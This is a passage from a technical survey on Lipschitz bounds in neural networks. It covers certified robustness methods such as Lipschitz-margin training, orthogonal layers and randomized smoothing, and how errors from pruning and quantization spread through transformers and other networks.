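They also trained the same design without limiting its Lipschitz constant. It kept 45.9% accuracy against the attack, but its certified accuracy was zero. Its Lipschitz bound was about 2,500, so a certificate at radius 1.58 would have needed a margin of about 5,600. A certified accuracy of zero may therefore mean only that the bound is too loose to certify any input. CLEVER scores cannot replace the certificate, because they estimate a safe distance without proving it.

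### Training for a large certified radius

Tsuzuku and colleagues build the certificate into the training loss. At each step, their method estimates the network's Lipschitz bound L, adds √2 · c · L to every score except that of the correct class, and then computes the usual loss. Here c is the radius they want to certify. With L = 10 and c = 0.1, the added amount is 1.41. If the correct class scores 5 and the runner-up 4, the loss is computed with scores of 5 and 5.41, as if the network had misclassified the input. Training can reduce this loss by widening the margin or lowering L. Estimating L takes about as much computation as adding one image to each batch.

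On a small digit classifier, this raised the median certified radius from 0.012 to 1.02. An attack on the ordinarily trained network typically succeeded at a distance of 0.97, so for half the images, the new network was provably robust to perturbations large enough to usually fool the old one. Since pixel values run from 0 to 1, a radius above 1 also rules out any attack that changes only one pixel.

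Tsuzuku and colleagues split the shortfall of the certificate into three factors, using the steepest gradients they could find to estimate the constants:

| Source of the shortfall | Ordinary training | Lipschitz-margin training |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated bound against global constant | 39.9 | 1.42 |
| Global constant against constant near the input | 1.13 | 1.02 |
| Constant near the input against the attack's success | 1.82 | 1.15 |

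For the ordinary network, almost all of the loss came from the looseness of the calculated bound. Training against the bound made the network smoother and the bound tighter. The looseness may be overstated, since a search for steep gradients can miss the steepest.

For a 16-layer network that classifies house numbers, the median certified radius was only 0.029, and accuracy was 96.4%, against 98.3% with ordinary weight decay. Tsuzuku and colleagues raised the radius to 0.08 by changing some layers and training for a larger radius c, but accuracy fell to 86%. If c is too large, the best solution is a network that gives the same output for every input.

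*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) builds the same quantity into the network's output by adding an extra class whose score is the runner-up's plus √2 · L · r. If the extra class has the highest score, the margin is too small to certify the answer at radius r, and the network abstains. The network needs this option because any classifier with more than one answer is unstable at inputs on the boundary between two answers. The extra class is also included in training, so the network learns to avoid it on real images.

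Later losses distribute the available margin more selectively. One encourages a large gap only between the scores of the correct class and the runner-up, and another puts less weight on images that already have a large enough margin.

### Layers that preserve distances

Most current work avoids estimating L by building every layer with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Dividing each weight matrix by its spectral norm achieves this, but the product bound is still loose if neighbouring layers are poorly aligned. Orthogonal layers do not have this problem because all their singular values are 1, so they preserve all distances.

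ReLU does shrink distances, since it sets negative numbers to zero. Many of these networks therefore use MinMax, which sorts each pair of numbers. It computes |x| with no loss in the bound:

1. The first layer turns x into the pair (x, −x)/√2.
2. MinMax turns this pair into (|x|, −|x|)/√2.
3. The last layer subtracts the second number from the first and divides by √2, which gives |x|.

Each step has constant 1, so the product bound is 1, which is also the true constant. A ReLU network for |x| has a product bound of 2.

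*Parseval Networks* keeps W close to orthogonal during training by adding a penalty that grows as W moves away from orthogonality, but this does not guarantee a Lipschitz constant of 1. Other methods train an unrestricted matrix and convert it into an orthogonal one. The Cayley transform, for example, takes a matrix A whose transpose is −A and computes (I − A)⁻¹(I + A). If A is a 2 by 2 matrix with entries −t and t off the diagonal, the result is a rotation by 2 arctan t, so t = 1 gives a quarter turn. Luo and colleagues note that the transform cannot produce an orthogonal matrix with an eigenvalue of −1, such as a half turn.

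For convolutions, the conversion applies to the small matrix at each frequency. This requires Fourier transforms in training and use, which take a lot of compute in large networks. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids both the conversion and the convolutions. Its optimizer updates each orthogonal matrix by multiplying it by a near-identity rotation, which a few terms of a series approximate well when the steps are small. Once per pass through the data, it replaces each matrix with the nearest exactly orthogonal one.

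LipNeXt replaces convolutions with shifts, moving a sixteenth of the channels one pixel in each of four directions and leaving the rest in place. Hu and colleagues justify this with a theorem that a single-channel convolution with wraparound preserves all distances only if its filter has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. The theorem holds when the image is at least about twice as wide as the filter, as is usual, but can fail for smaller images. For example, the filter (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) also preserves all distances on a ring of three numbers. Removing the shifts reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.0% to 62.2%.

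### Current results

The usual radii for these networks are 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, or about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42, for pixel values between 0 and 1. On CIFAR-10, a perturbation of size 36/255 can change either a single colour value by 36 out of 255 levels or all 3,072 values by 0.65 of a level each.

The table compares LipNeXt with AOL, a 2022 design by Prach and Lampert with nearly orthogonal layers, and BRONet, a 2025 design by Lai and colleagues that uses Fourier transforms. Some of the networks were also trained on images generated by a diffusion model. All figures are percentages on CIFAR-10, as Hu and colleagues report them.

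| Network | Weights | Generated images | Accuracy | Certified at 0.14 | At 0.28 | At 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 136 million | no | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| BRONet | 68 million | no | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | no | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| BRONet | 68 million | yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
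| LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

When LipNeXt was trained without generated images, quadrupling its size raised its accuracy but lowered its certified accuracy at the two larger radii. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting on a small dataset. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement that each doubling of the training set adds about 5% of certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, so each additional image helps less as the set grows.

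On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for radii of 0.14 and 1. They compare them with BRONet and with LiResNet, an earlier network by some of the same researchers:

| Network | Weights | Generated images | Accuracy, trained for 0.14 | Certified at 0.14 | Accuracy, trained for 1 | Certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | no | 45.6 | 35.0 | 18.8 | 14.2 |
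| BRONet | 86 million | no | 49.3 | 37.6 | – | – |
| BRONet | 86 million | yes | 52.3 | 40.7 | – | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 55.9 | 40.3 | 40.2 | 21.1 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 57.0 | 41.2 | 41.0 | 22.4 |

At radius 0.14, the largest LipNeXt leads BRONet with generated images by only half a point, with about 23 times as many weights. The gain at radius 1 is larger. In tests on 400 of the ImageNet classes, doubling the width from 1,024 to 2,048 and again to 4,096 raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 26.2% and then 30.0%, so accuracy was still rising at width 4,096. The universal law of robustness is consistent with larger networks doing better, but it is too imprecise to predict these numbers.

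### Transformers

LipNeXt borrows ideas from transformers, such as position embeddings and simple mixing between neighbouring patches, but leaves out attention because its Lipschitz constant is hard to control. Gupta and Verma kept attention. They took vision transformers already trained on ImageNet and made them certifiable in three steps:

1. They replaced dot-product attention with Kim and colleagues' distance attention and retrained the attention layers.
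2. Layer by layer, they alternated between moving every weight a little towards zero and correcting the weights so that the layer's outputs stayed close to the original ones.
3. They fine-tuned the whole network.

Here are the results for four of their 14 models, with certified accuracy at a radius of 0.14:

| Model | Weights before conversion | Bound before step 2 | Bound at the end | Accuracy at the end | Certified accuracy |
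|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-T/16 | 5.7 million | 2 × 10²⁷ | 10.9 | 57.9% | 21.7% |
| DeiT-T | 5.7 million | 5 × 10²⁷ | 13.6 | 67.2% | 17.3% |
| ViT-S/16 | 22 million | 1.1 × 10²⁸ | 72.9 | 69.2% | 0% |
| ViT-L/16 | 304 million | 1.6 × 10³⁸ | 1.7 billion | 77.8% | 0% |

The other ten models, with 22 to 196 million weights, also had a certified accuracy of 0%. Certifying an input at radius 0.14 requires a margin of about 2.2 when the bound is 10.9 and about 14.6 when it is 72.9. An attack at the same radius found few harmful changes for ViT-L/16, which kept 74.8% accuracy, so the 0% reflects the size of the bound.

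Even the two positive results need caution. Gupta and Verma explain how they bound attention, MLPs and the patch-embedding layer, but not how they handle normalization layers, whose Lipschitz constant can be in the hundreds. If their calculation leaves these layers out, the final bounds are too small and the certificates are invalid.

On smaller datasets, the same method certified far fewer images with transformers than with convolutional networks. On CIFAR-10, a transformer with 4.1 million weights reached a certified accuracy of 33.1% at a radius of 0.14, while a convolutional network with 2.5 million weights reached 69.1%. The 69.1% may be too optimistic, because it is only 1.5 points below the result of the much larger BRONet from 2025.

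Attention blocks designed to be 1-Lipschitz, such as those of Furuya and colleagues, do not yet guarantee robustness to adversarial images. Their bound of 1 holds only for a fixed context, but an attacker can change every patch of an image at once.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing makes a classifier Lipschitz without bounding any of its layers. It makes many copies of the input, adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, runs an ordinary classifier on them, and returns the class predicted most often. The resulting classifier is smooth because two nearby inputs produce almost the same distribution of noisy copies.

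The smoothness follows from a lemma about any function with values between 0 and 1. Let p(x) be the function's average over the noise around x, and let Φ⁻¹ convert a probability into the matching point on the standard normal curve, so that Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28. Then Φ⁻¹(p(x)) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, however steep the original function is. If the original classifier splits the space along a flat boundary, the constant is exactly 1/σ.

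If p_A and p_B are the vote shares of the two leading classes, the difference between their transformed scores has a constant of at most 2/σ. The certified radius is therefore

(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

With σ = 0.5 and shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the certified radius is 0.64. This is the same margin certificate, but the noise sets the Lipschitz bound, regardless of the network's depth or design. Smoothing can therefore certify a pretrained transformer whose own Lipschitz bound is 10²⁸, provided the transformer still recognizes noisy images. That condition is demanding on ImageNet, where noise with σ = 0.5 typically moves an image by a distance of about 194. However, random noise rarely points in a harmful direction, and a network can often classify noisy images correctly at distances where an attack would easily succeed.

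The exact vote shares are unknown, so the method estimates them from samples. If all of 1,000 noisy copies get the same answer, one can be 99.9% confident that the true share is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of at most about 2.5σ. With 100,000 copies the limit is about 3.8σ. Hu and colleagues estimate that the method needs thousands to tens of thousands of runs per image, which is why most published tests use at most 1,000 images. The guarantee can also be wrong, typically with a probability below 0.1%. A 1-Lipschitz network needs one run and has no sampling error.

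Smoothing is the better choice when the required radius is large, or when a network is already trained and too large or too steep to bound. A Lipschitz-bounded network is better when the radius is small and answers must be fast.

### The cost in accuracy

Critics object that certified networks make more mistakes on ordinary inputs. The largest LipNeXt classifies 57.0% of ImageNet photographs correctly. In Gupta and Verma's tests, the original ViT-L/16 classified 82.6% correctly with less than a sixth as many weights.

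This loss comes from requiring a margin and from using layers that make the bound easy to prove but the network harder to train. A Lipschitz constant of 1 does not cause it by itself, since rescaling the scores to reach that constant changes no prediction. The same LipNeXt design reached 57.0% when trained for a radius of 0.14 and 41.0% when trained for a radius of 1. Part of the trade-off is unavoidable, because two images of different classes that are less than 2r apart cannot both be correctly classified with a certified radius of r. On CIFAR-10, larger networks and generated images have raised the accuracy of certified networks to 92.7%, so some of the gap came from too little capacity and data.

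### From the theorem to the computer

The certificate is proved for exact arithmetic, but programs compute it with rounded numbers. Many of these systems also estimate spectral norms with the power method, which underestimates them if it stops early. If the estimate of L is 10% too low, the certified radius is about 11% too large.

Tsuzuku and colleagues add an error term that turns the estimate into an upper bound with a known probability. When they run the method from 128 random starting points and keep the largest result, the bound fails with a probability below 10⁻¹². Small deviations from exact orthogonality also compound across layers. If 96 matrices in a network each had a spectral norm of 1.001, the product bound would be 1.10, so every radius that assumes a bound of 1 would be 10% too large.

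Brau and colleagues describe a more serious failure. Tobler, Syeda and Murray used a proof-checking language to examine the published code for Leino and colleagues' method. The theorem was correct, but the code implemented it incorrectly, with flaws that an attacker could exploit. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of the MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although the researchers could find adversarial examples within that distance.

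### Are small changes the right threat?

The usual certified radius, a Euclidean distance of 0.14, gives no guarantee against larger changes, which an attacker is free to make. On a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a sticker of 50 by 50 pixels that changes each colour value by 0.5 moves the image by about 43, around 300 times that radius. A slight rotation that a person would hardly notice can also move the image far outside the radius.

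Defenders of certificates can argue that a network which fails under invisible changes is unlikely to be reliable under larger ones, and that a proof at least ends the cycle in which stronger attacks break each new defence. This supports certificates as a minimum standard, but it does not show that certified networks resist stickers or rotations. It may be better to certify networks under a different distance. Brau and colleagues point out that the certificate's derivation does not depend on images or on any particular norm, so it works for any distance in which someone can bound the network's Lipschitz constant.

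### Certificates for text

For language models, the choice of distance matters even more, because a certificate for small changes to embeddings may cover no text except the original.

If distance compares two texts position by position, inserting one word at the beginning shifts every later word, so the whole text appears to have changed. The Levenshtein distance instead counts the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other, so one extra word counts as 1.

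For example, suppose a classifier gives every run of three consecutive words in a review a number between −1 and 1, and calls the review positive if the total is above zero. Replacing a word affects at most three runs and changes each by at most 2, so the total changes by at most 6. Inserting or deleting a word changes it by at most 5. The total therefore has a Lipschitz bound of 6 in edit distance, and a review with a total of 20 stays positive after any three edits. A certified radius below one edit covers only the original review.

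Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) apply this principle to neural networks. According to Brau and colleagues, the method extends the Levenshtein distance to bound the Lipschitz constant of each layer, and a single run of the network then gives a radius as a number of edits. The method benefits from layers in which each output depends on only a few neighbouring words, as in the example. In a transformer, one edit can affect the vector of every other token through attention, so a useful bound is harder to obtain.

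Edit distance is also a poor measure of changes in meaning. A small change to the pixels of a photograph almost never changes what it shows, but inserting "not" into a sentence can reverse its meaning. A classifier certified against any one-word edit to "the film was good" must give the same answer for "the film was not good", so it will be wrong about one of them. Such certificates suit tasks where a few edits should not matter, such as recognizing the topic of a long document despite typing errors. They offer little protection against an attacker who can add whole sentences to a prompt, since each added word counts as one edit.

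## What does a Lipschitz bound say about pruning and quantization?

Pruning removes weights or whole units from a network, and quantization stores the network's numbers with fewer bits. Both reduce the resources needed to run the network, but they also change the function it computes. A Lipschitz bound on the layers after a compressed layer limits how much the error this introduces in that layer's output can change the final output. For ordinary deep networks, this limit is far too large to be a useful guarantee, and measured errors are much smaller.

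### Replacing one layer at a time

Suppose a network applies the layers f₁, …, f_L in order, and compression replaces each f_ℓ with an approximation g_ℓ. Let h_ℓ(x) be the output when only the first ℓ layers have been replaced, so that h₀ is the original network and h_L is the fully compressed one.

The networks h_(ℓ−1) and h_ℓ differ only in layer ℓ. In both, layer ℓ receives the same input z from the compressed layers before it, and the original layers follow. If K_ℓ is the Lipschitz constant of all the original layers after layer ℓ, then

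‖h_ℓ(x) − h_(ℓ−1)(x)‖ ≤ K_ℓ · ‖g_ℓ(z) − f_ℓ(z)‖.

Write e_ℓ for the error ‖g_ℓ(z) − f_ℓ(z)‖ of layer ℓ. By the triangle inequality, the total change in the output is at most the sum of the L single changes:

‖h_L(x) − h₀(x)‖ ≤ e₁K₁ + e₂K₂ + ⋯ + e_L K_L.

K_L is 1, because nothing follows the last layer.

Suppose each of 12 layers introduces an error of 0.01. If the later layers don't amplify errors, every K_ℓ is at most 1 and the output error is at most 0.12. If each layer can double an error, the bound is 0.01 × (2¹² − 1), or about 41. The first layer contributes about half of this, because its error passes through 11 more layers.

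By the same argument as for the margin certificate, compression can't change the predicted class if the output error is below the margin divided by √2. A margin above 0.17 is enough for an error of 0.12, but an error of 41 requires a margin above 58. For the 12-layer pre-norm transformer whose layers each have a bound of about 100,000, an error of 0.01 in the first layer gives an upper bound of about 10⁵³ on the output error.

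### Where to measure each error

The inequality uses each layer's error on the inputs it receives in the compressed network. The original network's activations are easier to use, since one run supplies them for all layers, and they also give a valid bound if the constants are those of the compressed later layers. Combining original activations with original constants is not valid.

Suppose both layers of a two-layer network return their input unchanged, and compression turns the first into x + 0.1 and the second into 10x − 9. At x = 1, the first layer's error is 0.1, and the second layer makes no error on its original input, because 10 − 9 = 1. Both original layers have Lipschitz constant 1, so combining their constants with these errors gives a bound of 0.1. This bound is invalid, because the compressed network returns 10 × 1.1 − 9 = 2 instead of 1, an error of 1.

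Both valid versions of the bound give exactly 1. The first adds the second layer's error of 0.9, measured on its actual input of 1.1, to the first layer's error of 0.1. The second multiplies the first layer's error of 0.1 by the compressed second layer's Lipschitz constant of 10.

The inequality holds for any single input and for root mean square errors over a dataset, so layer errors measured on a calibration set bound the output error only on that set. A guarantee for all inputs requires the largest error each layer could make on any input.

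### From weight changes to layer errors

If a layer multiplies its input x by W, and compression changes W to Ŵ, the layer's error is at most ‖W − Ŵ‖ · ‖x‖. Quantization that rounds weights to a grid with spacing s moves each weight by at most s/2, so for a 768 × 768 matrix the spectral norm of the change is at most 384s. If the rounding errors behave like independent random numbers, the norm is only about 16s. Going from 8 bits to 4 reduces the number of levels from 256 to 16, which makes the spacing 17 times as large if the range stays the same.

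A Lipschitz constant measures a network's sensitivity to its input, not to its weights. The function wx + b has constant |w| whatever b is, yet raising b by 1 moves every output by 1. Changing w by 0.01 moves the output by 10 at x = 1,000, however small w is. Gamba and colleagues' inequality connects the two sensitivities in one direction only, so the output of a network with a small Lipschitz constant may still change a lot when its weights are rounded.

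*An Information-Theoretic Justification for Model Pruning* (Isik, Weissman and No, 2022) bounds the output error using only the original and compressed weights. For a fully connected network with ReLU or a similar activation function, the bound is the sum of all layers' relative weight changes ‖W − Ŵ‖/‖W‖ multiplied by the product of their weight norms. Lengths are sums of absolute values, and the bound holds for inputs of length at most 1 when compression doesn't raise any layer's norm. It applies to both pruning and quantization. With 12 layers of norm 2 and a relative change of 1% in each, the bound is 0.12 × 4,096, or about 490.

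The product of norms doesn't depend on how the network is compressed, so Isik and colleagues drop it and minimize the relative weight changes. They assume the weights follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak at zero than a bell curve and fits the pretrained networks they examined. Under this assumption, the best possible code sets some weights to exactly zero: a quarter of them at one bit per weight and a sixteenth at two bits. They conclude that good compression has to include pruning, explicitly or not. The conclusion depends on weight error being a good stand-in for output error, which is doubtful for language models.

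### Pruning methods with guarantees

*Data-Efficient Structured Pruning via Submodular Optimization* (El Halabi, Srinivas and Lacoste-Julien, 2022) removes whole units or channels, then recomputes the next layer's weights by least squares so that that layer receives nearly the same signal as before. Suppose two units always output the same number a, and the next layer multiplies them by 1 and 2 and adds the results. Removing the second unit loses 2a, but raising the first weight from 1 to 3 restores the sum exactly. The method chooses the units to keep one at a time, each time adding the one that most reduces the error.

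El Halabi and colleagues prove that if the method keeps k of a layer's n units, the squared layer error is at most exp(−γk/n) times the squared size of the original signal, where γ lies between 0 and 1 and is lower when units are useful only in combination. Multiplying this limit by the squared Lipschitz constant of the later layers gives a bound on the squared output error.

They describe this error as exponentially decreasing, but k can't exceed n, so the factor never falls below about 0.37, even if the method removes nothing. Their proof gives a much stronger result for redundant layers. If 10 units are enough to reproduce a layer, keeping 100 gives a factor of exp(−10γ), which is about 0.00005 when γ is 1.

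Their theorem for pruning several layers in sequence has a gap because it adds up squared errors. Twelve errors of 0.01 that point in the same direction add up to 0.12, whose square is 0.0144, but the sum of their squares is only 0.0012. Adding the errors before squaring fixes this. The proof of their sharper theorem, for a variant that corrects earlier errors, treats the Lipschitz constant of several layers as equal to the product of the layers' constants. The theorem therefore needs the product bound, which can be much larger than the actual constant.

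El Halabi and colleagues compared three variants of the method, using 512 unlabelled training images and no retraining:

- The first prunes every layer independently, on the original network's activations.
- The second works from input to output and tries to preserve the signals of the partly pruned network.
- The third also works from input to output, but tries to restore the signals of the original network, so later layers can undo some of the earlier errors.

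The third variant usually did best. On a residual network for CIFAR-10 with 27 pruned layers, the independent variant did much worse than the other two, as one would expect if errors build up with depth. On another network, with nine pruned layers, all three did about equally well.

The guarantee contributed little to these results. The algorithm does not use the Lipschitz constants, and El Halabi and colleagues chose how much to prune in each layer by measuring accuracy. On both CIFAR-10 networks, simple rules such as removing the channels with the smallest weights performed nearly as well when combined with the same least-squares correction.

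Baykal, Liebenwein and colleagues (*SiPPing Neural Networks*, 2019) prune individual weights instead. They define a weight's sensitivity as the largest share it contributes to a unit's output on any of a small set of inputs. If two weights contribute 0.9 and 0.1 to an output of 1, their sensitivities are 0.9 and 0.1, and removing the second lowers the output by 10%. The researchers prove that, with high probability, the relative error is at most a constant times the sum of the removed weights' sensitivities, including on new inputs from the same distribution.

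Contributions of opposite sign make the bound worse. If a unit adds 10 and −9, a 1% error in each can change the result, 1, by 0.19. The bound for a whole network therefore multiplies each layer's error by a factor for such cancellation and by the layer's "condition number". The condition number limits the relative error in the output that a relative error in the layer can cause, so it replaces K_ℓ when errors are relative.

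In experiments that alternated pruning and retraining, the method did about as well as removing the smallest weights, a rule that has no guarantee. It was clearly better than that rule only when Baykal and colleagues pruned networks before training. On CIFAR-10, removing the smallest of the random initial weights reduced accuracy to 10%, the level of guessing, once more than 90% of the weights were gone. The method's guarantee compares the pruned network with the one before pruning, so it no longer applies after retraining.

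### Pruning and quantizing language models

Retraining a large language model after compression takes a lot of compute, so the usual methods compress it layer by layer with a small amount of calibration text. SparseGPT, a pruning method, and GPTQ, a quantization method, compute new weights that keep each layer's output close to the original on that text. Wanda, a simpler pruning method, removes the weights whose size multiplied by typical input size is smallest. Researchers usually measure the damage by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next tokens that would give the same uncertainty as the model's predictions, so lower is better.

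The error in a layer's outputs, which depends on the activations, can predict perplexity much better than the error in its weights. *Cross-Layer Subspace Coupling for LLM Compression* (2026) compares nine ways of compressing a model and finds a rank correlation of 0.97 between perplexity and output error. The correlation between perplexity and weight error was −0.43, so configurations with smaller weight errors tended to have worse perplexity. This is evidence against judging compression by weight error alone, although the comparison covers only nine related configurations and measures weight error differently from Isik and colleagues.

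Small layer errors can still add up to a large output error. *KVSculpt* (2026) compresses the keys and values that a language model stores for earlier tokens, rather than its weights, but the resulting errors pass through the same layers. Its layer errors were within 2 to 8% of the smallest achievable. However, the mean squared error in the hidden vectors grew between 220-fold and 5,800-fold from the first layer to the last, so the distances grew about 15-fold to 76-fold. The layer error on one text was 2.4 times that on a second, but the model's final predictions changed 14 times as much on the second. Minimizing layer errors ignores the factors K_ℓ, and the actual amplification differs from one text to another.

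*LACE-SVD* (2026), which replaces weight matrices with products of smaller ones, therefore adds a correction for errors that build up along the residual connections. It keeps this correction only where doing so brings a layer's output closer to the original. When it divides the compression among the 32 layers of LLaMA-7B according to their effect on the loss, it compresses the middle layers most and the first and last layers less. If every layer amplified errors equally, the inequality would favour sparing only the early layers, so the last layers must be sensitive for some other reason.

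The effect of an error depends on its direction as well as its size, but a Lipschitz constant does not account for direction. In a pre-norm transformer, an error parallel to a token's vector mainly changes the vector's length, and the next normalization layer largely removes that change. *Disentangling Representation Evolution in Transformers through Directional Decomposition* (2026) splits the compression error of the attention layers in Qwen3-4B into a parallel and a perpendicular part. The perpendicular part clearly separated four settings, one with 4-bit weights and three with half the weights removed. It made up most of the total error, so the total would probably have separated the settings nearly as well.

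### Why real errors stay far below the bound

The inequality gives the worst case, in which the errors of all layers point in the same direction at the output. If 12 errors of 0.01 reach the output unchanged in size but in unrelated directions, they add up to about 0.035 instead of 0.12.

The Lipschitz bound also assumes that every error lies in the direction that the later layers stretch most. For example, a 100 × 100 matrix with one singular value of 1 and 99 singular values of 0.1 has a Lipschitz constant of 1. A signal in its most stretched direction keeps its length, but random noise spread evenly over all directions shrinks to about 14% of its length.

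Arora, Ge and colleagues reported in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach* (2018) that trained networks attenuate noise in this way, and they based a compression method on it. According to Baykal and colleagues, the resulting bounds for the compressed network hold only on the training set. Compression errors may also shrink less than random noise does, because their direction depends on the weights and the data. In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) linked both compression and the spread of perturbations to a spectral structure that language models learn during training.

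In transformers, the relative error can also shrink while the absolute error grows, because each block adds its output to the token's vector, which therefore tends to grow from layer to layer. If the vector grows tenfold while the error grows fivefold, the relative error halves. At the end of a pre-norm transformer, the relative error matters more than the absolute error because the final normalization layer rescales every vector to a controlled size.

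### Error growth in six transformers

Basu, Basu and Deb (2026), in *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers*, measured this effect in six language models. They added a small perturbation to the embeddings and tracked the squared relative error, which is the squared length of the error divided by the squared length of the hidden vector. They use ρ for the squared relative error after a layer divided by its value before the layer, so the relative error shrinks when ρ is below 1.

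They also removed half the weights of each model. The last column gives the factor by which this multiplied perplexity.

| Model | Parameters | Steps between layers with ρ below 1 | Largest ρ | Perplexity after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 117 million | 11 of 11 | 0.96 | × 120 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 345 million | 21 of 23 | 2.05 | × 122 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 1.9 billion | 13 of 23 | 1.11 | × 3 |
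| LFM2-2.6B | 2.6 billion | 19 of 29 | 1.12 | × 7 |
| Mistral-7B | 7.2 billion | 17 of 31 | 1.14 | × 11 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 18 of 35 | 1.33 | × 42,922 |

The relative error shrank in 99 of 152 steps. It shrank at every step only in GPT-2 Small, and in the three largest models it shrank in at most about two thirds of the steps. Basu and colleagues conclude that residual connections contract compression errors in general, but this fits GPT-2 much better than the newer models. LLaMA-2-7B, which they used for other tests, had a ρ of 9.41 in its first layer.

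They show for GPT-2 Small that the relative error shrinks because the hidden vectors grow. The first layer makes the vectors about 11 times as long and has a ρ of 0.25, which means the relative error halved. The absolute error must therefore have grown about 5.5-fold. The layers themselves are steep, and Basu and colleagues measured Jacobian norms of roughly 300 to 13,000 for the blocks inside them.

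The values of ρ did not predict how well different models tolerate pruning. GPT-2 Small shrank errors at every step but tolerated pruning far worse than Qwen3.5-2B, which amplified them at 10 of 23 steps. Basu and colleagues call contraction necessary but not sufficient, though their table shows that a model can tolerate pruning without contracting at every step. They attribute much of the difference to the models' width and redundancy. They name several possible factors in the collapse of Qwen3-8B but say they have not isolated the cause.

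Two features of the experiment limit what it can show about compression. The perturbation entered at the embeddings, whereas pruning creates new errors in every layer. The experiment also pruned with a simplified version of Wanda that used no calibration text, and this omission exaggerates the damage. With calibration text, removing half of Mistral-7B's weights raised its perplexity only from 6.15 to 8.4, a factor of about 1.4.

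The measurements were more useful within one model. Compressing one matrix in the first layer of GPT-2 Small raised perplexity from 23 to about 460,000, while compressing any one of layers 6 to 10 left it below 30. This agrees with the inequality's prediction that early errors do more harm, but the harm did not decline smoothly with depth, dropping about 250-fold between two neighbouring early layers.

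A layer's position in the network matters most when compression is severe. Unpruned LLaMA-2-7B has a perplexity of 5.47. Pruning half the weights of every layer with Wanda raised it to 6.94, and pruning 70% raised it to 70.5. ATP, which spares the early layers, gave 6.88 and 22.3 at the same overall sparsities. Basu and colleagues derived a similar schedule from their ρ values. It did as well as ATP, but they had used ATP's results to set one of its constants.

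They also used ρ to choose whole layers to delete, assuming that a layer with ρ near 1 does little. In LLaMA-2-7B, deleting any one of 21 of the 31 layers they tested raised perplexity by less than 0.5. Deleting the eight layers with ρ nearest 1 gave a perplexity of 14.6, compared with 23.8 for an established criterion based on how much each layer changes its input's direction. On Mistral-7B, the established criterion did better.

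### Norm growth is not a Lipschitz constant

Basu and colleagues also use the layer-by-layer inequality, but they replace each Lipschitz constant with the ratio of the hidden vector's length after the layer to its length before. In the models they measured, the product of these ratios stayed below 530, far smaller than the products of true Lipschitz bounds, and the estimated output errors were about 1 to 17.

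They acknowledge that the ratio doesn't limit how much an error can grow. A layer that computes x + 100(x − 1) leaves x = 1 unchanged, so its ratio is 1 there, but it turns an error of 0.01 into 1.01. The small product therefore describes how the vectors grow on the texts they tested, and doesn't support their argument, made in one passage, that residual connections tighten the bound.

The study includes twelve theorems machine-checked in the proof language Lean. They bound the error of a single pruned matrix multiplication and give some rules for combining errors, but none bounds how errors grow through attention or normalization. Because the matrix bound is proven, the 4.6 million checks without a violation confirm only that the code computes it correctly.

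### What compression does to the Lipschitz constant

Removing weights can make a layer steeper. The matrix [[1, 1], [1, −1]] has spectral norm √2, or about 1.41. Changing the −1 to zero gives [[1, 1], [1, 0]], whose spectral norm is about 1.62, because the two inputs no longer partly cancel in the second output. The effect can be much larger in bigger matrices. A 64 × 64 matrix of 1s and −1s with perpendicular rows has spectral norm 8, and setting the −1s, about half the entries, to zero raises the norm to at least 28.

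Deleting rows or columns never raises the spectral norm, because deleting a column has the same effect as setting one input to zero, and deleting a row only drops an output. In the maximum norm, the Lipschitz constant is the largest row sum of absolute values, so setting any entry to zero can't raise it either.

These rules apply to single matrices, and therefore to the product bound, but not to the network's true constant. In the earlier cancellation example, max(0, x) − max(0, x), deleting the second unit raises the true constant from 0 to 1, while the product bound falls from 2 to 1.

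Recomputing the next layer's weights after pruning can instead increase their norm. In the earlier example with two identical units, the norm rises from √5, about 2.24, to 3. If both units copy an input x ≥ 0, the network computes 3x before and after pruning, so its true constant stays at 3. The product bound falls slightly, from √2 × √5, or about 3.16, to 3.

Quantizing a layer's weights from W to Ŵ can raise or lower its spectral norm by at most ‖W − Ŵ‖. In networks built from orthogonal layers, these increases compound across layers, as do other deviations from exact orthogonality.

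Quantizing the activations, by contrast, turns the network into a staircase function, which has no finite Lipschitz constant unless its output never changes. The quantized network's output can still stay close to that of a network with a finite Lipschitz constant.

### Robustness after compression

Suppose the original network has a Lipschitz bound of L and a margin of M at some input, and the compressed network's output always stays within e of the original's. The compressed network then gives the same answer for every change to the input smaller than

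M / (√2 · L) − e/L.

With M = 2, L = 10 and e = 0.5, the certified radius falls from 0.141 to 0.091. The method works even when quantized activations leave the compressed network without a Lipschitz constant. But the error limit e must hold for every input within the radius, and calibration data can't establish that. If compression changes only the weights, it is usually simpler to compute a new Lipschitz bound for the compressed network and use the ordinary certificate.

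A compressed network that keeps its accuracy hasn't necessarily kept its robustness. Latorre and colleagues' small MNIST network kept its accuracy after losing 95% of its weights, but accuracy on unaltered images doesn't depend on how far those images lie from a class boundary. Attacks can also make networks with quantized activations look more robust than they are, because rounding causes the gradient masking that Goodfellow described. A fair test has to replace the rounding step with a smooth one when computing gradients.

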